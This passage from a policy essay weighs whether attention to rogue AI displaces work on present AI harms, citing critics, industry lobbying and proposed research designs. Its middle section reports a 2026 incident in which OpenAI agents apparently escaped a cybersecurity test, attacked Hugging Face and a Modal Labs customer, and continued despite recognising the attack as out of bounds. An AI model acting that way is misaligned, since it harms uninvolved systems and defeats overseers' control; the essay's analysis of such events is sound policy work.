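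xAI fits the critics' theory better. It signed only the safety chapter of the EU's Code, then went to court against Colorado's law on discrimination. A company that accepts duties about hypothetical disasters while fighting a law about unfair decisions is just what Gebru's argument would lead one to expect. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, and one company's choices don't show how the industry behaves. Nor do public positions reveal what companies ask for in private meetings.

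Swoboda and colleagues think it would be foolish to use existential risk as a diversion, because frightened voters and politicians tend to demand more regulation. They also mention a 2024 complaint in which OpenAI whistleblowers alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. If that is true, OpenAI wanted less discussion of danger in at least some settings, though it could still have preferred general warnings from its chief executive to specific ones from its staff.

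### "Rogue" as an excuse

The 2026 break-ins gave critics a real case to argue about. In PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026), a September interview, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute said that the story of machines going rogue was a distraction from the real problem. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, blamed the company for neglecting basic engineering practices that could have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. The AI Now Institute's page on the interview quotes her as saying that it is a "convenient framing" to give the models autonomy or intent they do not have, because OpenAI can then escape responsibility while making its models seem extremely powerful.

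Khlaaf's argument differs from the one critics made in 2023, which was that rogue AI was a distant possibility that drew attention from harms people were already suffering. Khlaaf was talking about harm that had already happened, and said that the word "rogue" drew attention from the company that caused it.

Her claims about OpenAI's conduct are well supported, since the company had missed several warnings and left its agents a way out. It is less clear that the agents lacked autonomy. METR found that many of them recognised the attack as out of bounds and carried on, and no employee had told them to do it. That finding does not depend on whether machines have intentions in the human sense.

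Calling the agents rogue also doesn't have to excuse OpenAI. If a dog gets out through a broken fence and bites someone, the victim can blame the owner for the fence and still say that the dog attacked without orders. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, took roughly this position. It used the phrase "rogue AI" and called on Congress to investigate after reports that OpenAI's agent had also compromised a customer's system at a second company, Modal Labs.

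Khlaaf's warning still matters for how officials write about such events. If they write that an agent "escaped", they may leave out who designed the test, who saw the alerts and who decided to continue.

### The opposite complaint

Some people think that the focus on present harms draws attention from loss of control. Angus Colwell made an early version of this argument in the *Spectator*, in a piece mocking Harris's speech. He complained that she hinted that AI could kill everyone and then moved on to discrimination.

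The argument has become more serious since the Hugging Face attack. The headline on *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026) described the attack as exposing "a huge blind spot in AI policy". Helen Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and was once on OpenAI's board. The phrase doesn't identify the cause, which could as easily be secrecy at the companies or a shortage of experts in government as too much interest in bias.

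The same four claims also apply in reverse, with present harms drawing attention from rogue AI. A minister who has just dealt with a scandal over wrongful benefit decisions may have no time for a danger that might never arise. Elected politicians also have a standing reason to put present harms first, because voters who suffer them can complain to their representatives, and no one has yet been harmed by a global AI takeover. The counts of official documents are consistent with politicians putting present harms first.

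The 2025 Paris summit comes closest to an example of one set of concerns displacing the other. Its statement covered energy use, work and information integrity but no longer mentioned loss of control. The New Delhi declaration a year later is harder to explain this way, because it did not contain the word "risk" and left out both discrimination and loss of control. Growth, development and national sovereignty seem to have displaced both.

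Neither complaint makes much sense if reducing one kind of harm also reduces the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that AI's present effects on society and politics can worsen other threats to humanity, which resembles Kasirzadeh's account of accumulative risk. The paper describes how this could happen but does not measure how much any present harm adds to the danger. Its argument gives officials a reason to look for policies that reduce both kinds of harm, but it does not show that every policy on bias also protects against loss of control.

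### How to tell displacement from coexistence

Most evidence on both sides shows only that concern about rogue AI and concern about present harms have existed at the same time. Each topic's share of attention can be an especially misleading measure. In an invented example, a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings on AI one year, all about discrimination and privacy. The next year it holds ten more on those subjects and adds ten on rogue AI. The share of hearings about present harms has halved, but their number hasn't changed. If the committee had instead kept to ten hearings and given four of them to rogue AI, there would have been four fewer on present harms. But the committee might have dropped those four even without the rogue AI hearings, for example because a new law had dealt with their subject.

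To show that interest in rogue AI displaces work on present harms, researchers would need a good estimate of what would have happened without that interest. The break-ins of July 2026 offer an unusual chance to make one, because they were sudden and ministers had not planned for them. Researchers could count parliamentary questions, hearings and enforcement cases about algorithmic discrimination in the months before and after the news. They could then compare countries where the break-ins became a major political issue with countries where they did not. If work on discrimination fell only in the first group, that would be much better evidence of displacement than newspaper editorials.

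The best evidence that the focus on rogue AI takes money from work on present harms would be a budget document showing that a government closed a named programme on those harms and moved its funds or staff to frontier AI. Evidence that it displaces legislation would be a timetable or a minister's letter showing that a finished bill on discrimination lost its place to one on loss of control, rather than stalling because companies objected to it.

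Testing the claim about companies also requires a comparison. Lobbying registers and records of ministers' meetings could show whether companies that warn about loss of control oppose rules on present harms more often than companies that dismiss the danger. If they do, Gebru's suspicion would look much stronger. If Meta and Nvidia oppose such rules as often as OpenAI and Anthropic, the warnings probably don't drive the opposition.
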